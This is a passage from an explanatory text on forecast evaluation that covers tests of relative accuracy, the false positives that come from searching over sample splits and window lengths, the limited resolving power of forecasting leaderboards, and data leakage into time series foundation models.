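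Giacomini and White's test cannot handle a growing window, because with unlimited data the larger model would eventually estimate its coefficients perfectly and could no longer forecast worse than the smaller one. Clark and McCracken's test, which also compares the accuracy of models with their estimated coefficients, allows growing windows, but only for nested linear models. They also note that there is little evidence on how short the sliding window must be, relative to the test period, for Giacomini and White's approximation to be good.

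Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test, which checks whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts the next loss difference. If so, a forecaster can tell in advance which method is likely to do better. For example, two methods may be equally accurate on average while one is reliably more accurate after interest rates rise.

They used it to compare three ways of forecasting American economic series from 146 variables, at horizons of one, six and twelve months. For four price indexes, none of the three could be distinguished from a simple model that uses only the index's past values. For four measures of real activity, the best method was Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards preset values. A procedure that dropped predictors one at a time often did worse than the simple benchmarks.

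The shop owner wants to choose a method for 2026, so she cares about accuracy in use. With few forecasts, though, she will rarely get a statistically significant result on either question.

### Trying several cuts or several windows

All these critical values are valid only if the researcher chose one cut and one window length before seeing the results. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every cut between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the most favourable result. With one useless extra predictor, a test at the 5% level then finds a significant improvement 15% of the time. With five useless predictors, the rate is nearly 22%. At the 1% level, the false positive rate ranges from 3.7% to 5.5%.

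The misleading results tend to come from late cuts, which leave a short test period. Trying only cuts between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to raise the false positive rate above 10%. An early cut makes real improvements easiest to detect because it leaves more forecasts to test. This favours early cuts, but the calculation assumes stable coefficients and measures accuracy at their true values.

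They correct for this by calculating the p-value at every cut and comparing the smallest with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

They applied this to monthly American stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap in yield between risky and safe corporate bonds seemed to predict returns if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. The dividend yield's smallest p-value was below 0.1% and remained significant after the correction. Four summary factors from 131 economic variables seemed to improve inflation forecasts for many sample splits after 1979, but this result was also no longer significant after the correction.

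Rossi and Inoue studied the same problem for window lengths. They simulated samples of 200 observations in which the forecasts were equally accurate, and had a researcher try every sliding window from 30 to 170 observations. Tests at the 5% level gave false positives in 17.5% of cases for non-nested models, 19.9% for nested models and 25.3% for a test of whether a model's errors are predictable. Trying only five lengths still gave false positives in 12.9% to 14.5% of cases. In a separate calculation, the problem persisted in very large samples.

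They propose calculating the statistic for every window length in a range chosen in advance and using either the largest value or the average, each with its own critical value. For non-nested models and windows from 15% to 85% of the sample, the largest statistic must exceed 2.75 rather than 1.96.

Testing over many windows also protects the forecaster from an unlucky choice of window. In one simulation, a model was better than its rival for the first 160 of 200 observations and then lost its advantage. A test with a window of 20 detected the advantage 90% of the time. With a window of 160, the forecasts began only after the advantage had gone, and the test detected it 6% of the time. A test using the largest statistic over all windows detected it 65% of the time, and one using the average detected it 39% of the time.

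The conclusion can depend on whether a test uses the largest or the average statistic across window sizes. Rossi and Inoue tested whether differences in interest rates predict exchange rates better than a random walk, using monthly data for eight countries from 1973 to 2008. With a single window of 120 months, the model beat the random walk in two countries. With the largest statistic it did so in six, and with the average in only one. They read the results as stronger evidence for predictability than earlier studies had found. But the gains came mostly from short windows, so the evidence is stronger that some window would have worked than that a typical one would.

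To test accuracy in use, Rossi and Inoue take the smallest statistic across window lengths, so they reject equal accuracy only if it fails at every length. The largest statistic would be the wrong choice, because it could lead them to reject equal accuracy even when it holds at one length. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods are equally accurate with a window of 100, and one of them is better at every other length.

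### When relative accuracy changes

A single average can hide a model that wins in recessions and loses in expansions. Diebold points out that the forecaster can calculate his statistic by regressing the loss differences on a constant, with standard errors that allow for correlation. She can then add a variable for the state of the economy:

$$d_t = a + b\,z_t + u_t,$$

where $z_t$ is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. For models A and B of the business-cycle example, whose squared errors were 1.0 and 1.2 in expansions and 6.0 and 3.0 in recessions, $a$ is −0.2 and $b$ is 3.2. The estimate of $b$ still rests on only as many recessions as the record contains.

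If a forecaster doesn't know when the change occurred, she can average the loss differences over a moving stretch of dates. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test compares the largest of these averages with a critical value that accounts for having searched many stretches. The test detects lasting changes well but short recessions poorly. In a 60-month stretch with an eight-month recession, the average difference between A and B is 0.23, although it is 3.0 during the recession. With a two-month recession, as in 2020, the average is −0.09, so A appears better throughout.

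Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, let the loss depend on an economic variable instead of the date. The loss changes, abruptly or gradually, when the variable crosses a threshold estimated from the data. They found that the term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates, did not help to forecast American stock returns on average, but beat the benchmark when economic growth was low. Job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improved forecasts of industrial production when financial conditions were tight. When the state cannot be observed directly, another approach treats the average loss difference as switching between two hidden levels and uses the observed differences to estimate when it switches.

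A forecaster may also want to know whether a single model has stopped working. Another test by Giacomini and Rossi, for forecast breakdown, subtracts the model's average in-sample loss from each out-of-sample loss and checks whether the differences average zero. Out-of-sample loss is normally somewhat higher even on a stable series. If the forecast is the mean of $w$ observations with noise variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is $s^2(1-1/w)$ in sample, compared with the $s^2(1+1/w)$ given earlier for new data. With $w = 48$, the gap is about 4% of the noise variance, and the test has to allow for it before the forecaster can attribute a higher loss to a change in the process.

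### Diebold's objection

Diebold thinks researchers have misused the test he and Mariano designed to compare forecasts. Most use it to compare models they have fitted themselves. They have the whole sample, and splitting it throws information away. For two nested linear models with normally distributed errors, the classical F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test, so an out-of-sample test is less powerful.

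He also rejects the usual defence that out-of-sample testing is needed to prevent overfitting. The Akaike and Schwarz criteria (AIC and SIC) do so by inflating the in-sample mean squared error (MSE) of a model with $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations:

$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/T}\,\text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC} = T^{k/T}\,\text{MSE}.$$

With 60 observations and 12 coefficients, the Akaike criterion multiplies the in-sample mean squared error by 1.49 and the Schwarz criterion by 2.27. Out-of-sample tests give researchers another way to search for a good result, because they can try several places to split the data. Diebold still finds out-of-sample comparisons useful for learning when and why a model did well, for example in different business cycles.

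In their *Comment* on his 2015 article in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, Hansen and Timmermann argue that it is much harder to get a spurious result out of sample than in sample. Adding a useless predictor always improves the in-sample fit but makes out-of-sample forecasts worse on average, so a researcher has to try many models before one looks good out of sample by chance.

In a simulation of 50 observations that no predictor could explain, a single model with four predictors has a 5% chance of reducing the in-sample total squared error by at least 9.49 times the noise variance. To have the same chance out of sample, a researcher has to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from 20 candidates. If she searches all combinations of four from 25 candidates in sample, her chance is above 70%.

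This advantage depends on using ordinary critical values, and much of it disappears if a researcher compensates the larger model for its extra coefficients, as Clark and West do. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample tests have little power to show whether a predictor's true coefficient is zero. They recommend reporting in-sample results too, because when a model forecasts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample, the good forecasts are probably due to luck.

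Like Diebold, Giacomini and White see little reason to split the sample when the data are stationary and the question concerns the true coefficients. Diebold's argument against splitting is strongest for an economist testing a theory on stable data. Someone choosing a method for next year faces both estimation error and a changing process, and full-sample criteria do not account for the change.

### How many places a leaderboard can tell apart

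Forecasting models are now often compared on public leaderboards. The busiest, GIFT-Eval, ranks models that forecast series they were not trained on. A model's score is its average rank over 97 tasks. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated the smallest difference in score that such a leaderboard can reliably detect.

The 97 tasks come from only 28 datasets, and a model that does well on one task from a dataset tends to do well on the others. Sikder and Pillutla therefore treat each dataset, rather than each task, as one independent piece of evidence, much as a forecaster with several test periods should treat each period. They define the smallest detectable difference as the one that a test at the 5% significance level would find 80% of the time, which is about three standard errors.

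In September 2026, that was 6.8 rank places on GIFT-Eval. Neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.91 places apart, and the whole top ten spanned 11.0. The leader was 4.25 places ahead of the runner-up, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 10.9. Separating typical neighbours would take about 48 times as many datasets. The table shows similar results for other boards. It counts separated pairs without correcting for the nine comparisons.

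| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Smallest detectable gap relative to the typical gap | Neighbouring pairs in the top ten that the test separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, counting every series | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 | 2.0 | 5 of 9 |

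BOOM is the only leaderboard that separates its top ten models, and it does so only if all its series are treated as independent. If series from the same domain share shocks, the grouped figure is safer.

A model's average rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. In one week of September, three new entries joined GIFT-Eval, and three older ones in the top ten reversed their order although nobody had rerun them. Sikder and Pillutla counted 43 such reversals across four leaderboards, in 31 of 226 updates. By mid-November, GIFT-Eval had grown from 128 displayed entries to 170, and the smallest detectable difference had grown to 17 places, while the typical gap was 0.48.

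The way an evaluator runs a model can change its error by more than the gap between top-ranked models. When Sikder and Pillutla shortened the history given to four models to 512 observations, the errors of two of them rose by 15%, more than the 12% gap between the best and worst of the top ten. None of the leaderboards they examined records how much history each model received.

### One company, two winners

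Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, varied the evaluation choices on data from their own company, Field Nation, a marketplace for technicians. They compared 24 methods and a simple reference on 67 months of spending by 1,887 business customers. The company's method takes spending from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

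The company's method came second of 19 for the total value of work completed on the marketplace each month, and no other method was significantly better. For individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The two comparisons covered different sets of methods and used different forecast origins and error measures. When Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and the same eight origins for both, the company's method was still second for the total but 17th for customers.

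This is because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total, which typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, against 32% for the median customer. Almost any seasonal method can forecast the smooth total. The advantage disappeared quickly when the total was split. By average rank, the company's method was fifth for the total and twelfth when the customers were divided into only five groups. On public sales data from Walmart, a method of the same kind came first for the total and last for individual series.

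The Diebold–Mariano test used 126 forecast errors for the total and 66,068 for customers. If the average loss difference is a hundredth of its standard deviation and the errors are independent, the statistic is 0.11 in the first case and 2.57 in the second. A difference too small to matter can therefore be statistically significant in a large panel. Customers' errors are also not independent, because one month's shock affects many customers. Islam and Mohammed averaged the loss differences within each calendar month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better, so the result for customers does not depend on treating their errors as independent.

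The choice of error measure also changed some results. LightGBM had a lower average scaled error per customer than the company's method, but a significantly higher error when all customers' errors were pooled. For customers with intermittent demand, ranking the methods by their prediction intervals gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by their single-number forecasts (rank correlation 0.02). An account manager who needs a forecast for each customer has a strong reason to replace the company's method, but a planner who needs only next month's total does not.

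## Information from the future that spoils the test

The Diebold–Mariano test takes the forecast errors as given, so if one model's forecasts used data from after their origins, the test may show a significant advantage that disappears in actual use. Even when the series is split in time order, later data can enter the forecasts while the forecaster prepares the series or collects the inputs, and a ready-made model that she downloads may already reflect them. Choosing a model's settings on the test data causes a similar problem, so forecasters keep a separate validation sample.

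Hewamalage and colleagues think that leakage happens more easily in forecasting than in other machine-learning tasks and is harder to avoid. With a rolling origin, data move from the test period into the training window as the origin advances. The forecaster therefore cannot keep the test data entirely separate, and has to rely on her program to add each value to the training data at the right time.

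### Preparing the whole series before the cut

Forecasters often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1 before fitting a machine-learning model. Suppose the shop owner rescales her whole record at once, using the simplified sales of 1,200 a month until June 2024 and 900 afterwards. Every month up to June becomes a 1. At an origin in 2023, those ones reveal that later sales in the record never rise above 1,200 and at some point fall below it. She avoids this by rescaling with the highest and lowest values from the training window alone, and recalculating them at each new origin.

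Smoothing leaks more directly. A centred three-month average replaces each value by

$$s_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3},$$

so the smoothed figure for June 2024 is (1,200 + 1,200 + 900) ÷ 3 = 1,100, which already includes a third of July's drop. A forecast for July that repeats this figure misses by 200 instead of 300.

On a random walk whose steps $\varepsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the same forecast is

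$$y_{t+1} - s_t = \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon_{t+1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_t,$$

with variance $5\sigma^2/9$. Its root mean squared error is 25% lower than that of persistence, which no honest forecast can beat on such a series. A model that receives both the raw and the smoothed values can do even better, because $y_{t+1} = 3s_t - y_t - y_{t-1}$ gives the next value exactly. An average of the current and earlier values only would leak nothing.

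Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated the effect with empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into components ranging from fast oscillations to a slow drift. They simulated a random walk and, from each of 50 origins, forecast each component 20 steps ahead and added up the results. When they decomposed the whole series once, before the test, the root mean squared error was 3.12, compared with 3.46 for a persistence forecast. When they decomposed again at each origin, using only data up to that point, the error was 5.65.

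The slow components explain the difference because they are smooth curves fitted to the entire record, so at any forecast origin they already bend towards the values that follow. This leak made a method that was 63% worse than persistence look like the best one. The leaking version's advantage over persistence was not quite significant (p = 0.067), while the evidence that the version without the leak was worse than persistence was overwhelming. The study cites three published papers that presumably decomposed or rescaled their series before splitting them.

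At each origin, the forecaster also has to recalculate any summary features that the model takes as inputs, such as the strength of the seasonal pattern, using only the data available at that point. This can take a lot of computing time.

Two checks catch most leaks of this sort. The forecaster can replace every value after an origin with random numbers and run the program again. If the forecast from that origin changes, the program has used later data. She can also run the whole procedure on many simulated random walks. A method that regularly beats persistence on these series must be using later data.

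### Inputs that arrive too late and figures that change

A value can be dated before the forecast origin and still be unavailable at that time. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics of the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they get it on the morning of the day it predicts, so it is a same-day forecast.

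Electricity traders have to submit their bids before the market closes for the next day. In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) therefore leave a gap between the moment of the forecast and the first hour it covers. The model may use only what a trader would know at that moment, including forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand but not the demand that later occurred. In their test on 2025 prices, adding such inputs reduced the mean absolute error of one model, Chronos-2, from 4.70 to 4.11. Using recorded demand instead of forecast demand would probably reduce the error further, but traders could not reproduce that result when bidding.

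Benchmarks do not always exclude information that would be unavailable when a forecast is made. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, includes some on European electricity demand in which models may use three inputs for the whole forecast horizon. These inputs appear to be weather data reconstructed after the event. If so, every model that can use them receives a perfect weather forecast, and part of its advantage over models that cannot would disappear in practice.

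Economic data raise a further difficulty because statistical agencies revise them. An agency publishes a first estimate of a quarter's growth some weeks after the quarter ends, then corrects it as more complete records come in, sometimes years later. A researcher who downloads the series today gets the corrected figures, so her test uses better data than forecasters had at the time.

Suppose next quarter's outcome is $0.8x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the final figure for this quarter and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. A test on final data gives an expected squared error of 1. In real use the forecaster has only the first estimate, $x - r$. If the revision $r$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no connection with the noise, her expected squared error is

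$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 0.5^2 = 1.16.$$

The test understates the error by 14%, even though the program handled every date correctly.

The remedy is to use the version of the data that existed at each origin, which economists call a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps past vintages of many American series in its ALFRED archive. The forecaster must also choose which version of the outcome to score against. The first release suits someone whose decisions depend on the headline figure, while a later release suits someone who wants to know what the economy did.

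In fev-bench, the tasks on monthly American economic data use a single vintage, from August 2025, for forecasts from 20 origins. All models receive the same revised history, so the revisions probably distort the comparison between models less than they distort the error figures. The comparison may still favour models that rely on many indicators at once, since they use more revised figures.

### One series that reveals another's future

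When a forecaster fits one model to many series, the training data for one series can contain information about the test period of another. Suppose she trains on two neighbouring shops, using data up to June 2024 for shop A and up to December 2025 for shop B, and tests on shop A's later months. If a new competitor took customers from both shops after June 2024, the training data already contain the drop that she asks the model to forecast for A. The M3 and M4 competition series carry this risk because they do not line up in time. Ending the training data for every series at the same calendar date prevents it.

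An experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid shows how much information from the future can lower a model's test error. They forecast metro ridership with a model trained only on other series, such as bus, road and train traffic. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the metro test period, and 248 when they continued through it. The error fell by 43% even though the model never received any metro data. This is close to the worst case, since all the series rise and fall with the same working days and holidays.

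### Models that arrive already trained

The newest forecasting models make a common cut-off date hard to enforce. Time series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are large neural networks that are trained once on a huge collection of series and then forecast new series without further fitting. The forecaster still chooses an origin and gives the model only earlier values, but the model's training data may include the months she is about to test.

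Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct from indirect leakage. In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself or a copy of it. In indirect leakage, the training data included related series from the same dates but not the test series, as in the Madrid experiment.

Direct leakage is hard to avoid because developers and testers use the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. The same data can also appear under different names. One electricity demand dataset in a public archive is another dataset from that archive with its values divided by 1,000.

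The overlap differs greatly between models. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, compared 137 datasets with the training sources that developers had documented. The overlap was 12 datasets for TimesFM 2.0, 19 for Chronos and 132 for the first version of Moirai, a model from Salesforce. These figures do not measure how contaminated the usual benchmarks are, because the 137 datasets include a collection published specifically for training.

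To study indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices from around the world, to forecast the American S&P 500 index through the crash of early 2020. In one version the data for the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran to the end of 2020. Up to the start of May, the mean absolute error was about 217 points in the first version and 190 in the second. After that the errors were almost equal. The 12% improvement came from less than 1% of the training data, which suggests that a few related series can be enough to leak information about the future. The result varied between runs, and the version with later data had the lower error in eight of ten.

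### How much the leakage helps

Meyer and colleagues mention documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%, but cases that attract attention are unlikely to be typical. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect in Chronos, a released model, using daily rainfall from American gauges for 2010 to 2014. By matching the values day by day, they confirmed that the model's training files include some of the gauges but not others nearby in the same network.

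Chronos forecast the gauges in its training data slightly worse than the other gauges, at all four model sizes. Models whose developers do not list these gauges among their training data also forecast them worse, so the gauges were probably harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difficulty, Yang and colleagues found that the data were compatible with an advantage from training on a gauge's own record of at most about 5% of the model's loss, or just under 6% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

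The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the tighter figure depends on the difference having gone in the opposite direction. The neighbouring gauges also recorded much of the same weather as the included ones, so the comparison measures only what direct leakage adds to indirect leakage.

A simpler design would compare a model's accuracy on data from before and after its release, because the model cannot have been trained on data recorded after its release. Yang and colleagues tried this and rejected it. For one version of Chronos, the loss was about 8% lower on data from after June 2024 than on older data from the same group of gauges, the opposite of what leakage would produce. A simple rainfall statistic, calculated without any forecasting model, could also distinguish the two periods, so the comparison would mostly have measured a change in the rain.

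Pan and Ezzat tested models on a well-known set of electricity prices from a 2014 competition and on their own set from 2025. Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, was the best of four foundation models on the old prices but third on the new ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could the difference in market and decade, as Pan and Ezzat acknowledge.

Yang and colleagues then added exact copies of rainfall series, near-copies, and blends with another series to training data, and continued training several models. They counted how many times a model had to be trained on a series before it forecast that series noticeably better than others. The table gives the number of exposures at which they could first detect an effect, with 320 as the maximum.

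| Model | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM (two versions) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small version | none | none | none |

In a second run that checked the models more often, the larger Chronos model reacted after 8 exposures. The researchers estimated that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records only about once, and almost never the same long stretch, which would explain the small effect on the real gauges. The true thresholds are probably higher, because the planted copies made up 19% of the training data and came last, making them easier to memorize.

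These numbers don't show that leakage is harmless in general. Even near-copies affected TimesFM, and its original training passed over the data several times. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the makers of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard retrained Moirai without the benchmark's training data, and its scores got worse on most of the affected datasets.

### Familiarity with a kind of series

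Testing on data from after the training period removes both kinds of leakage, but a model may still have an advantage on the types of series that dominated its training. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared thirteen methods on data from January 2026 onwards. The foundation models performed best on Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality. Theta, a simple classical method, ranked first on Danish electricity data, and the methods were indistinguishable on exchange rates.

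The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best foundation model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Google also trained TimesFM mostly on page views. To separate familiarity with page-view data from the difficulty of the series, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six foundation models against each other on the same series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The researchers describe the effect as modest and do not claim to have proved what caused it, since TimesFM might suit such series for other reasons.

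They also state that every model came out before the test data began. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, date to 31 August 2026. According to its documentation, the page views in its training data end in November 2023, so the test data were probably new to it, but that relies on the developers' account rather than on its release date. The older TimesFM-2.5 did almost as well on the daily and weekly page views, so the finding does not depend on the newer model.

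Whether a model's familiarity with the kind of data in a test spoils the result depends on what the reader wants to forecast. Someone forecasting Wikipedia traffic will benefit from that familiarity as much as the test suggests. But a shop owner, whose sales may resemble nothing in the training data, would be misled by an average that gives page views heavy weight.

### Removing the affected tasks

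Shchur and colleagues accept that leakage will occur in fev-bench and try to limit its effect on the ranking. Anyone who submits a foundation model must declare which of the 100 tasks use data the model was trained on. The benchmark then replaces the model's scores on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that saw none of the data. Dropping the tasks only for that model would leave models with scores on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

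To check that this choice did not drive the results, they removed the ten tasks that at least one model had declared, leaving out Moirai 2.0, which had declared 28. The ranking of the other models stayed the same. But they had already replaced the suspect scores in the original ranking, so the check only compares two ways of removing leakage. It does not show that the ranking would have stayed the same with the leaked scores included.

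The method also depends on developers making honest and complete declarations. These cover only datasets at the same frequency as the test data, so a developer may train on hourly data and be tested on daily totals of the same series without declaring it. Meyer and colleagues would count that as leakage. The declarations also don't cover indirect leakage from related series.

### Forecasting before the outcome exists

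Meyer and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should let developers train on any data but test models only on new series recorded after the latest training date of any model being compared. A live benchmark does this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 17 public datasets, including river flows, cryptocurrency prices and air quality. The system repeatedly gathers the latest values, asks each model for a forecast, and scores the forecast when the outcome is known.

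Models join such a benchmark at different times, which makes their average errors hard to compare. Suppose model A joins in June and model B in September. A misses by 2 in each of the calm summer months and by 5 in each month from September to November, an average of 3.5. B misses by 4 in each of its three months. B has the higher average error, although it was more accurate than A in every month when both were running.

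LiveHouse-TS scores a new model only on outcomes from after it joined. Its long-run ranking compares models in pairs, using only the forecasting tasks that both attempted, and then averages each model's share of wins over its opponents. In the example, B wins every shared month. A model's score still depends on which opponents it overlapped with, so pairs that overlapped in different seasons remain hard to compare.

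The first results cover about a month in the middle of 2026 and only ten of the datasets, because the other seven had gaps. These results differ sharply from those of older benchmarks. On forecasts of a range of outcomes, Moirai 2.0 came first of twelve. Chronos-2, which ranks first on three fixed benchmarks, came seventh, and TimesFM-2.5 came ninth, behind the classical ARIMA.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to changing conditions, which some models handle better than others. Losing an unfair advantage does not explain the rise of Moirai 2.0 well, since it has more documented overlap than most models. But ten datasets are too few to separate closely matched models, as the leaderboards with more datasets showed. In Wen and colleagues' separate weekly rankings, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, which is hard to reconcile with an overall win for Moirai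 2.0. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 had the best average ranks by root mean squared error for forecasts of a single number, so Moirai 2.0's unexpected win may come partly from how the system converts each model's output into a range.

### What waiting costs

A live test yields its first error at horizon $h$ only after $h$ periods. With monthly origins, collecting $n$ errors takes $h + n - 1$ months, so 13 errors at a twelve-month horizon take two years. Shchur and colleagues consider this too slow for model development. TimesFM-3 appeared less than a year after TimesFM-2.5 was in use, so a model may be out of date before its long-horizon results arrive.

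Tests on recent data have a similar drawback even when nobody has to wait. Because Moghadasi and Ghaderi insisted on data from 2026, they had to shorten the monthly horizon from the usual 18 months to 8, and they had only one forecast origin for each group of series. This is the fixed-origin test that Tashman criticized, applied to more series.

A live test of a few months will almost certainly fall within one phase of the business cycle. For a foundation model, avoiding leakage therefore conflicts with testing over several phases. The developers could train a separate version on data up to each origin, but that multiplies the computing needed for training by the number of origins. A small model such as exponential smoothing avoids this problem because the forecaster can refit it at every origin, however far back.

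Simulated series partly avoid this problem, since no model can have been trained on them. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with up to 200 observations each, and forecast 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for any process and length, while each classical method was at least 2.2 times worse than the best in at least one case. But with four or more seasonal cycles of data, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the seasonal process that suited it. TimesFM-3's developers also used synthetic series in training, so its training data may have included similar series.

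The shop owner has an advantage over the benchmark makers because she has never published her sales, so no developer can have trained on them. A foundation model could still have learned about the same months indirectly, from national retail figures. If she wants to compare a foundation model with her own small model, she can score both on the months after the foundation model's last training date, and test the small model alone on the earlier years. If the developers don't give that date, she can start from the month after the release.
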